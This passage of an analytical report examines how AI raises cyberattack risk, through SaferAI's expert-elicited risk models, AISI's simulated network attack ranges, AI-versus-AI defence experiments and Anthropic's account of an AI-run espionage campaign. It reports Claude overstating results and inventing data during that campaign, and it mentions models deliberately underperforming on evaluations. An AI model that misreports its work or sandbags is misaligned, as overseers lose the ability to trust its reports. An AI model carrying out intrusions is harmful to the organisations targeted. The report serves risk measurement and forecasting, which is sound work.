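The vertical bar means "given", so each term is a conditional probability that also depends on the AI's ability. The stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods under 14 goals. It therefore divides an attack more finely than the seven-stage kill chain. Murray and colleagues include a stage only if failing it would end the attack.

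They connect all these quantities in a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities joined by arrows, in which the probabilities for each quantity depend on the quantities whose arrows lead to it. The network starts with the benchmark score, and arrows run from it to the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of passing each stage and the damage per success. These combine into an estimate of yearly damage. When a new model comes out, an analyst can enter its benchmark score and get a new estimate. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson et al., 2026) also uses Bayesian networks, to explore how much risk from AI-assisted attacks should count as too much.

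SaferAI's scores come from two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws taken from programmes that pay people to report them. The network represents an AI's ability by the hardest task it can complete. No data exist on how solving such a task affects a criminal's chance of getting into a company's network, so the researchers asked experts. For each factor, they described an AI that could reliably solve tasks up to a certain difficulty but none harder, and asked the experts to estimate the factor's value if attackers had that AI. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) had earlier tried this method on a single factor in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*.

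The experts followed a procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their reasoning in a workshop run by superforecasters and revised their answers individually. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts SaferAI approached took part. They covered only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware gang attacking a small business. It had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert made 50 estimates per round. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's own account of the project, reports that this one scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

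For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five simulated experts, each with a different professional profile. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

A computer then combines the estimates by repeatedly picking one expert at random, drawing a value for every factor from the range that expert gave, and multiplying the values. Each run uses only one expert's answers, so the results still reflect the view of someone who thinks AI will help at every stage, which averaging the experts at each stage would hide. The result is a spread of possible damages instead of a single figure.

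### Which factors AI raised most

Murray and colleagues compared attackers without AI, attackers with the best AI of late 2025, and attackers with a hypothetical AI that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. Late-2025 AI raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional increase in phishing by amateurs. In some scenarios AI mostly brought in more attackers, while in others it mostly raised the chance that an attack succeeded or the damage it did. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a 2026 workshop report, likewise describes some scenarios driven by new capabilities and others driven by higher volume or lower barriers to entry.

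The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts' reasons included a greater risk of being caught and a shortage of infrastructure. This fits poorly with the view that AI mainly adds speed and scale. However, more attackers also produce more attacks, and the modeled total volume did increase greatly in some scenarios.

The paper's summary lists three stages that gained most from AI: initial access (getting into the network), execution (running the attacker's code) and impact (doing the damage). The detailed results add privilege escalation (gaining wider permissions) and lateral movement (reaching other machines). The pattern varied widely between scenarios. For example, initial access was among the largest gains in many of them but showed a decline in others.

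The researchers measured gains by proportion, so a stage can show a large gain without being the bottleneck. Each stage's share of the credit depends on the logarithm of the ratio of its success rate with AI to its rate without. A rise from 10% to 20% therefore counts as much as a rise from 40% to 80%, although 80% of attackers still fail in the first case and only 20% in the second.

To find the bottlenecks, SaferAI separately measured each stage's share of the chain's total "surprisal". The surprisal of a stage with success rate p is −log p, which is zero when success is certain and grows as success becomes less likely. In the earlier four-stage example, with rates of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.6, the shares are about 3%, 19%, 64% and 14%. By this measure, the third stage is the main bottleneck, as expected, followed by the second, fourth and first.

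In the ransomware scenario that human experts assessed, the ranking of bottlenecks changed with the AI's ability. Without AI, privilege escalation was a larger bottleneck than lateral movement. With late-2025 AI, the order reversed, because most of the gain in the chance of success came from privilege escalation and little from lateral movement. Initial access was the second-largest bottleneck in both cases, but it became less important relative to the other two with an AI that solved every benchmark task. Of the published results, these come closest to showing which barrier would fall next, and they are useful because the point at which the order should change can be tied to a level of AI ability. They include no dates, however, and Murray and colleagues describe them as illustrative, not as a forecast, and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

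The results from simulated experts need even more caution. Two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, appeared to become less harmful with late-2025 AI. The simulated experts argued that unreliable tools could hinder an attacker. That may be true, but they also gave narrower ranges than the no-AI estimates had, and this alone lowered some averages. In the one scenario where the researchers could compare simulated and human experts, the simulated experts' success rates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimate of the overall increase in risk was in places more than ten times as large. If the same bias affected the other eight scenarios, their totals are too low.

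### Why the two approaches disagree about stages

Google DeepMind's experts found that attackers spend most on weaponisation and reconnaissance, both of which happen before an attack reaches its target. In SaferAI's models, the largest gains come after that point. Much of this difference comes from how the groups built their models. In several scenarios, Murray and colleagues set the success rate of reconnaissance and of preparing resources at 100%, reasoning that an attack that fails there never begins. Any help AI gives with preparation then has to appear as more attempts or better odds at later stages. They sometimes treated evasion the same way to avoid counting it twice. They also did not ask human experts about stages that attackers already passed at least 85% of the time.

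A stage can therefore be expensive but almost certain to succeed, which makes it a bottleneck under the cost approach but not under the probability approach. A stage that is cheap to attempt but likely to fail is a bottleneck only under the probability approach. Cost better predicts who can afford an attack, while probability better predicts how often attempts will succeed.

In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues prefer probability to cost because probability has the same meaning in every field, while cost requires converting time, money and knowledge into one unit. They accept that cost may give a simpler picture of uplift and regard the two approaches as complementary. Cost enters their models indirectly, since experts may consider it when they estimate how many attempts an attacker will make.

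### Relying on expert judgement

Both approaches depend on the opinions of a few people. Google DeepMind used ten experts from one company, and for six of the thirteen attacks only one of them made a full estimate, with comments from a second. In SaferAI's study, one expert's figure for an attacker with AI was a third of the figure without AI, and another expert gave the same answer at every level of AI ability. The experts also varied widely in whether they showed more uncertainty when they disagreed with the group. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* used expert estimates to calculate the expected damage from a possible AI capability. It reported a two- to fivefold rise in median yearly damage but warned that its small sample left all the figures highly uncertain.

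Murray and colleagues reply that no better method exists for many of these questions. Nobody can run a realistic trial in which top state hackers attack espionage targets with and without AI, and a trial can measure only AI systems that already exist. The nuclear industry has long used structured expert estimates for events too rare to count. When the numbers are published, critics can also point to the exact estimate they reject, which is hard to do with a phrase such as "significant uplift".

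The researchers tested one part of the process by secretly changing three of the twelve probabilities that an expert was due to review. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person and estimates for attacks without AI, where past incidents provide some guidance. It can't show that anyone knows what attackers would achieve with an AI that does not exist yet.

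A commenter on SaferAI's account questioned whether splitting the problem up helps at all, since experts could estimate the yearly damage directly from everything known about a new model. The commenter argued that if experts agree on all the small questions but not on the total, they must disagree with how the organisers combined the answers, and the calculation hides this. SaferAI's researchers answered that experts find narrow questions easier, that several older studies support breaking estimates up, and that a single total would not show where the risk comes from. They conceded that errors in combining the parts might cancel out the benefit, and said they would like to run both methods and use the direct estimates to correct the detailed ones. Of the two methods, only the detailed one can forecast which stage AI will ease next, even if the direct estimate of total damage turns out to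 be more accurate.

### Benchmarks that only partly match the stages

SaferAI examined more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and found only two that met its requirements. Neither tests social engineering (manipulating people), although several of the nine scenarios depend on it. The researchers still had to tie every factor they estimated, including the number of attackers, to one of these two benchmarks. Some experts said the benchmark task they were shown had little to do with the stage they were asked to estimate.

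The estimates also depend on the benchmark. In the ransomware scenario, estimated damage rose much more steeply with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores. SaferAI's researchers think this is partly because BountyBench is harder and partly because it is more realistic, so experts can infer more about real attacks from success on it.

Models can also become too capable for a benchmark to measure. Cybench scores rose from about 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 within 2025. Once an AI solves the hardest task, the network has no higher setting, so every later model gets the same risk estimate, even if it is more capable. The commenter similarly thought that Mythos Preview's benchmark scores were a poor guide to its likely impact.

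SaferAI's researchers agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably the work's main limitation and said they were adding simulated networks, records of AI behaviour and incident reports. These additions would help with relevance but not with weak elicitation. Murray and colleagues note in the methodology paper that weak elicitation or a model that deliberately underperforms would make every estimate in every scenario too low.

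### When attackers change their route

A basket of past attacks can understate how much AI lowers attackers' costs, because attackers can switch to a different route. Price indices with fixed contents have the same flaw. When one product becomes cheaper, shoppers buy more of it, and the index misses part of the saving. Suppose the usual route to some goal costs $60,000 and another costs $100,000, of which $80,000 goes on a single stage. If AI cuts the cost of that stage by three-quarters, the second route costs $40,000 and attackers have reason to switch to it. A basket that contains only the usual route shows no change, although reaching the goal now costs a third less.

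Rodriguez and colleagues expect this kind of adaptation, so they propose updating the basket, the bottlenecks and the tests as new incidents come in. This keeps the measurements current, but any warning they provide comes late, because a route enters the records only after attackers have begun to use it.

SaferAI's models assume one path for each scenario, apart from alternatives within a stage. They also hold defences constant and treat the four factors as separate. The commenter objected that these factors strongly affect each other. In the invented example with $20 million of damage, doubling the success rate to 4% doubles the damage to $40 million. If the higher profits attract 50% more groups, the damage rises to $60 million. If businesses then respond to the losses by improving their security, and the success rate falls back to 2%, the damage drops to $30 million. The models include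 neither of these reactions, though in this example they change the damage as much as the AI does.

The researchers agreed that being static was probably the model's biggest drawback. They could add links between the factors, but experts would have to estimate the strength of each link, and poor estimates might make the model worse. They left out improvements in defence because they expect attackers to adopt AI before defenders do. They also consider wholly new kinds of attack a small part of the risk over the next 12 months, the period the method is meant to cover. These reasons are reasonable for a model of the coming year, but they give much weaker support for using its "every task solved" setting to look further ahead.

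SaferAI had not yet checked its models against real incidents when it published its account. Murray and colleagues name one prediction that outsiders could check. One of the ransomware models implies that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, the number of "double extortion" attacks per gang, in which criminals lock and steal a victim's data, will rise substantially, and security companies should be able to notice the change. Even this test might give an unclear result, because gangs also change their methods for other reasons. Cl0p, a group once known for double extortion, now increasingly steals data without locking it, so the number of these attacks could fall while the harm from ransomware gangs grows.

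## The UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well a model combines skills by recording how far it gets through a simulated network attack without human help. Google DeepMind and SaferAI worked from tests of separate skills, so they had to estimate how those skills would combine in a real attack. AISI runs its tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks it builds for practising attacks and defence. In 2026 it published results for three ranges. The Last Ones is a small, weakly protected company network, Cooling Tower includes industrial control systems, and Zero Energy is a company network that follows many standard security practices.

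| Published | Model | Range | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
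| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. In March, AISI reported tests of seven models on its first two ranges. It reported the first complete attack a month later, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

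In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later version of the same model) finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement well. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would still do at least this well about 18% of the time. Stronger evidence of improvement is that the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before.

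Each run was limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit, so a higher one would probably have produced more complete attacks. AISI has also found that raising such limits changes both how well the best models score and how fast they appear to improve. A forecast based on these results therefore needs to specify a token limit as well as a model.

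Both ranges were easier to attack than a well-run company network because they had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A model that succeeds 3 times in 10 can keep trying under those conditions, but a real security team might block it after the first failed attempt. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

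### How complete attacks can appear suddenly

Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose by six, but the number of complete attacks went from none to three in ten. A simple calculation shows why these two measures can behave so differently. If a model has the same chance *p* of passing each of the 32 steps, and one failure ends the run, its chance of finishing is *p*³² and the average number of steps it completes is *p* + *p*² + … + *p*³².

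| Reliability per step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 3% |
| 95% | 15 | 19% |
| 97% | 20 | 38% |
| 99% | 27 | 72% |

Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 97% makes a complete attack eleven times as likely. A forecaster who counted only complete attacks would see almost none for a long time and then a jump. Tracking the average number of steps completed would give more warning.

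Real steps aren't equally hard, and the April figures give some evidence of this. Ten attempts averaging 22 steps make 220 steps, and the three complete attacks account for 96 of them, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps each. If every step had been equally hard and 30% of runs had finished, the failed ones would have averaged only about 12. Mythos Preview's failed attempts got further than that, which suggests that some later steps were harder than the early ones.

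A single hard step can also make success appear suddenly, with much less warning from the average number of steps completed. Several generations of models may stop at that step. If the later steps are easy, the first model to get past it may finish the whole attack.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, describes a stall of this kind. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones as far as step 11 and then stopped making progress. AISI points out that a model may stall like this because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it can't keep a long plan going. Tests of the missing skill would give forecasters the best warning in the first case, while longer tasks of any kind would be more informative in the second.

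### Stages that a stopped model never reaches

In its first attempts at Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview failed to finish the range, which focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The model got stuck in the sections that simulate ordinary office IT, so, as AISI noted, the result didn't necessarily mean that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. The failure was therefore weak grounds for listing industrial systems among the barriers that AI had yet to overcome.

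When a model works through a range from start to finish, the test measures later stages only in the runs that reach them. If no run reaches them, the results are the same whether the model would fail every later stage or pass them all.

In the May results, three of ten runs completed the attack. A run can't finish without passing the industrial stages, so at least 30% of the runs that reached those stages passed them. With so few runs, the true pass rate could be well below 30%. About a month earlier, there was no public evidence on the industrial stages, and it's impossible to know how much of this ability the April version already had.

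Google DeepMind's 2024 milestone method would have avoided this problem, because testers could have started the model beyond the office network. However, a prepared starting point may be tidier than the position a model would reach by itself. Using both kinds of test could show which stage stops a model now and whether a later stage would also stop it.

### The time-horizon trend

AISI had only two ranges, too few to draw a trend from complete attacks, so it used its larger collection of narrow tasks. Each task tests a skill, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a self-contained system, and has an estimate of how long a human expert would need. AISI uses a model's results to calculate the model's time horizon, defined here as the length of task it completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

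AISI then fitted an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. A doubling time of *d* months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) per year.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
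| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR, software tasks | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

Over two years, the November estimate implies tasks 8 times as long, and the February estimate about 34 times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then both well above both trends. AISI said it could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

METR, a research organisation, independently measures time horizons for software engineering. Its results are fairly close to AISI's February estimate, although its tasks cover a broader skill. This fits AISI's view, reported in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, that hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming. If so, progress on ordinary programming tasks could serve as a warning of progress in hacking, and testers can publish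 far more about programming than about hacking.

The February estimate does not depend heavily on any one model. Leaving out each model in turn gives doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The tests are less reliable for measuring long horizons, because only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI could tell that its horizon was long but couldn't measure its length. AISI had also timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks, and relied on experts' estimates for the others.

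The test conditions matter even more when forecasting a date from the curve. AISI limited each narrow task to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the budget for a range, so that it could compare old and new models. Without the limit, recent models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

A forecast based on Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes would have predicted a 20-hour attack far too late. The attack is 75 times as long, a little over six doublings, which would take about 50 months at the November rate or 29 at the February rate. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones little more than six months after Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5. The trend accounts for only part of the error. Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest hacking model of its time, the range allowed forty times as many tokens, and Mythos Preview finished 30% of its attempts, not 80%. But the prediction would have failed because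 of those differences, and a curve labelled only with task lengths does not show them.

AISI describes the curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law. The curve also doesn't measure individual stages of an attack. A longer horizon makes it more likely that a model can work through a long attack, but it doesn't show whether entering a network, moving through it or staying unnoticed will hold the model back.

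### Zero Energy

In April, AISI had warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. As part of its response, it spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy range with the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's authority on computer security, reviewed the design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no weak route planted for models to find.

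AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved the range in every completed run. An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

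AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote on the day of publication, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI had also been surprised earlier in the year. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026 and saw no sign that the acceleration was slowing. AISI could hardly have used its own trend to predict when a model would complete Zero Energy, because it could not say precisely how much harder that range was than The Last Ones.

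Perfect scores leave the true success rate uncertain, because a model with a 78% rate would still succeed in all twelve attempts about 5% of the time. Even so, these results are far better than those from April, when the best model finished an easier range in three of ten attempts.

The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to interpret because Sol belongs to OpenAI's cheaper line of models. OpenAI released Sol in July, and it failed every attempt, so Zero Energy seems to have gone from unsolved to fully solved within months. But part of the gap may come from comparing a cheaper model with a more expensive one, rather than from progress over time. AISI also noted that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

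Tests of single skills gave little indication of how far apart the models would be. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security skills, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on short, separate challenges. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% in simulated network attacks, and Sol averaged 94%. In finding and exploiting flaws, they scored 100% and 85%. If a model had a 94% chance of succeeding at each of 32 independent steps, it would complete the whole attack about 14% of the time. A modest difference in single skills can therefore produce a very large difference over a whole attack. The gap may also have come from a skill that the short challenges did not test.

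AISI's account of the models' behaviour points towards the second explanation. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. Zorz reports that none of the institute's earlier ranges had produced this behaviour. In the cost survey by Rodriguez and colleagues, attackers spent most on the two stages before an attack reaches its target, and some of that work is research of this kind. Zero Energy is the first of the three ranges in which models did such research within a complete attack. AISI said that the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating of the two models for cybersecurity.

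### Whether a human expert would cost less

Critics could object that hiring a human expert would have been cheaper than using AI to get the April result. If so, AI had reached the end of the attack chain without making attacks cheaper.

AISI's April post did not include the cost of a run with Mythos Preview, but its other figures allow an estimate of how low that cost would have to be for the model to be cheaper than a human expert. At $500,000 a year, the rate that Rodriguez and colleagues used for a Google security expert, an hour of work costs about $240 and the 20 hours needed for The Last Ones cost about $4,800. A model that succeeds in three attempts out of ten needs 3.3 attempts on average for each success, so it would be cheaper than the expert if each attempt cost less than about $1,440. If the expert earned a quarter as much, the limit would be $360.

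AISI estimated that a full run with Opus 4.6 cost about $85. A run with Mythos Preview would have had to cost 17 times as much to be more expensive than the highly paid expert, but only about four times as much to be more expensive than the cheaper one. The objection was therefore arguable in April, and its strength depended on the model's price and whom an attacker could hire.

By December it had become much weaker. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time, so there were no failed runs to pay for, and $168 pays for about 42 minutes of the $500,000 expert's time. Even at a quarter of that pay, the expert would have to take over a hardened network in less than three hours to be cheaper. Thesis9 points out that people spent five months building the range, not attacking it, though some reports compared those months with the model's five-hour run.

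These prices cover only the use of the model. AISI ran its tests with the safeguards switched off, so an attacker would also need a version without them. Constantin reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI then launched the model with tighter limits on higher-risk hacking help and required extra vetting for users who wanted broader access. The results therefore show what the model can do, but how much of that is available to the public depends on how well OpenAI's controls work.

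Users can get around a company's controls by removing the safeguards from their own copies of open-weight models. AISI found that recent open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. They were also cheaper, with a full range run costing an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, but neither finished The Last Ones. If the lag stayed at seven months, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview's April result by about November. AISI warned against assuming this, because its measurements did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jumps. Later in July, AISI and its US counterpart found that another leading open-weight model, Kimi K3, still trailed the best closed models.

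### Getting into the network

A complete attack on one of these ranges does not cover every stage of a real attack, because none of the three properly tested how an attacker first gets in. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower start when the attacker already has access. A mistake in Zero Energy's setup gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but AISI says they effectively began like an attacker with a foothold. The next version of the range will test starting from outside and starting from inside separately.

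Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker gains initial access to a network 10% of the time and that AI raises the chance of completing all the later steps from 30% to nearly 100%. The success rate of the whole attack rises from 3% to about 10% and can go no higher until initial access becomes easier. In SaferAI's ransomware study, the human experts ranked initial access as the second-largest bottleneck, both without AI and with the best AI of late 2025. If they were right, the 2026 ranges showed rapid progress on the steps after initial access but very little about one of the main obstacles to an attack.

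In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested how well AI systems break into a network and, separately, how well they attack from a foothold inside one. The web tasks covered 110 flaws in 15 real web applications, which are a common way into a network. The foothold tasks used eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. The best of the six systems tested, which used GPT-5.5, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the foothold tasks. With more specific hints, it solved 33.0% and 46.3%.

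GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, but its low scores here show that completing an attack on one small network does not make a model a reliable attacker elsewhere. The hints doubled its success on the web tasks, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in finding where to look. The two rates can't establish which stage is harder in general, because each depends on the tasks the researchers chose. Attackers can also get in without exploiting a web application, by tricking an employee or paying someone else for access, so a model's weakness at this stage may not stop them.

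Zero Energy also differed from most companies' networks in being small and having no cloud services or real users. Its software updates dated from before September 2026, some protections were off for technical reasons, and the models had a single narrow goal. Not all of these differences made the test easier, since a smaller network leaves less to search but also offers fewer weak points. AISI regards its results as a minimum because better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance might improve them. It did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

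### Attacks against active defenders

Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no person or AI system was watching for the attack and responding to it. The results therefore don't show whether the Astra models could go unnoticed or keep their access once somebody tried to remove them. AISI's two earlier ranges did not test this either.

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, set AI attackers against AI defenders. They first ran attacks on simulated networks with no defender, and the attackers succeeded between 41% and 100% of the time, depending on the scenario. They then repeated some scenarios with an AI defender that could strengthen the network, look for intruders and respond to them, and the attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%.

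The effect varied with the network. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker took over all 16 machines when nobody defended them and none when an AI did. In a company scenario, the defender slowed the attacker to a third of its earlier speed and cut the number of captured machines by 45%. A smaller defending model noticed the attacker ten times sooner in the same scenario but made serious mistakes in its response, and the attacker captured 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender. The smaller model would have scored higher on a test that measured only how quickly defenders noticed an attack.

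These results are limited evidence about the Astra models for several reasons. The experiments date from spring 2026 and used older models. Sessions on one of the platforms lasted 60 minutes, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took more than 15 hours. The defenders strengthened the networks as well as responding to attacks, so the drop in success reflects both. The researchers' employers are also in this market, as one works on AI for cybersecurity and the other supplies cyber ranges.

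Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that ranges with AI defenders will stay difficult as AI improves, because each new model can strengthen both sides. This is a good reason to build tests this way, but it is less reassuring about real networks, where an attacker may have the newest model while the defender has an old one or none. The smaller defending model failed, which shows how much such a difference can matter.

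The evidence on evasion is mixed. The AI systems that Liu and colleagues tested sometimes got past the protections on individual machines, but they also left warning signs and fell for decoys meant to expose intruders. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 52% of evasion challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol at 51%, while scores for network attacks and for exploiting flaws reached 100%.

Of the skills in Irregular's comparison, evasion is therefore the most likely to hold back an attack on a monitored network. However, one comparison showing no improvement between two models is weak evidence of a lasting barrier, especially in a year when a model solved AISI's hardest range the first time the institute used it. Irregular also reported that GPT-6 Astra had no success against fully hardened targets, although it solved every completed run of Zero Energy. The two organisations evidently set different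 standards for a hardened network, so a forecast that AI will defeat "hardened" networks by some date should specify the test and whether anyone will be defending the network.

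## A documented AI-run espionage campaign and the work left to people

The simulated attacks of 2026 showed what models could do in a test, but not whether real attackers could get the same results. The best-known public case of a real attack predates those tests. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code, its AI agent for programming. Over the next ten days, the company investigated, banned accounts and notified affected organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributed the operation with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

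The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means three to five, the group got into about 10% to 17% of its targets. The true rate could be higher, because Anthropic counted only the intrusions it could confirm.

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. Its short summary applies this figure to the whole campaign, while the full report applies it only to "tactical" work. Anthropic based the estimate on the number and pace of requests to Claude and did not explain how it weighted different kinds of work. It could see only what passed through Claude, so the estimate may leave out hours that people spent elsewhere, such as time building the software that directed the model.

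If people do only roughly 10% to 20% of the work, labour costs per attack fall and the same team can take on five to ten times as many targets, provided that labour was what limited it before.

### The decisions people kept

People made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign, by Anthropic's estimate. The company's account of each stage shows where those decisions fell.

| Stage | Work done by AI | Work done by people |
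|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Chose the organisations |
| Reconnaissance | Nearly all, on several targets at once | Gave general direction |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Found flaws, then prepared and tested attacks | Approved the move to active exploitation |
| Moving through the network | Collected login details and worked out what they opened | Authorised access to particularly sensitive systems |
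| Collecting data | Extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Keeping records | All of it | Passed continuing access to other teams |

The approvals took little time. In one example, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours on finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting data, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. If the operator's shorter times went with Claude's shorter times, and the longer with the longer, the operator accounted for about 3% to 5% of the total time in these examples.

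The operators may have kept the decisions in the right-hand column for reasons other than AI's inability to make them. A spy agency has to consider the diplomatic consequences of getting caught, and might want a person to approve an intrusion into a foreign government even if the model's judgement were perfect. Anthropic's account doesn't separate the decisions that needed a person from those the operators preferred to make themselves. A forecaster would need that distinction to predict which stage AI will take over next.

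### False reports of success

Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its results and occasionally made data up. It reported login details that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Checking false reports of success can use up much of the labour that AI saves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task takes a specialist ten hours. An AI can do it with almost no human labour, except that a person needs an hour to check each reported success. The labour per real success falls to one hour if every report is true, but only to five hours if one report in five is true, because a person must check five reports on average to find each real success.

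How long this limit lasts depends partly on whether software can do the checking. In September 2026, Dave Chismon, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that attackers' work suits automated tools because it has a clear measure of success (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By this reasoning, false claims about access should become a weaker limit fairly soon, because software can test whether a login works. There is no comparable test of whether a stolen document matters to an intelligence service, so people may have to stay involved in that judgement for longer.

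### Doubts about the account

Sceptics objected that Anthropic had released too little technical evidence for outsiders to check its account. The company did not name the victims, publish the evidence that led it to blame China, or release the traces, such as network addresses, that would let other defenders look for the same intruders. Anthropic said it had shared information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations. Some outsiders therefore had more information, but the public still depends on one company's account.

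Anthropic had competing interests in the report. It promotes Claude for cyber defence and used the report to recommend AI for that purpose, but it also had to admit that attackers had misused Claude. It made at least one serious error: its summary first gave the attack's peak speed as "thousands of requests per second", which it corrected a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. The lower speed is still far beyond what human hackers could sustain, but the mistake is a reason to treat the other striking figures with care.

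Critics also pointed to the small number of successful intrusions, but a low success rate matters less when each attempt takes little staff time. Suppose AI let the group attack 30 organisations with the staff it would otherwise have needed for five, and the group got into four. Without AI, it would have had to break into four of its five targets to do as well.

Nobody outside the group knows how many organisations it would have breached without AI. Anthropic described the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated, so it might have managed a similar campaign with more people. The case is good evidence that attackers have used AI at most stages of real intrusions, but weak evidence of uplift. Anthropic added that less experienced groups may now be able to carry out attacks like this one, which is a forecast because the group it caught was experienced.

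The campaign also relied little on custom malware or advanced new attack methods. Weaponisation was the most expensive stage on average in the cost survey by Rodriguez and colleagues. The case mainly shows AI coordinating known methods against many targets at once, and is weaker evidence that AI had made new methods cheap to develop.

### Other documented cases

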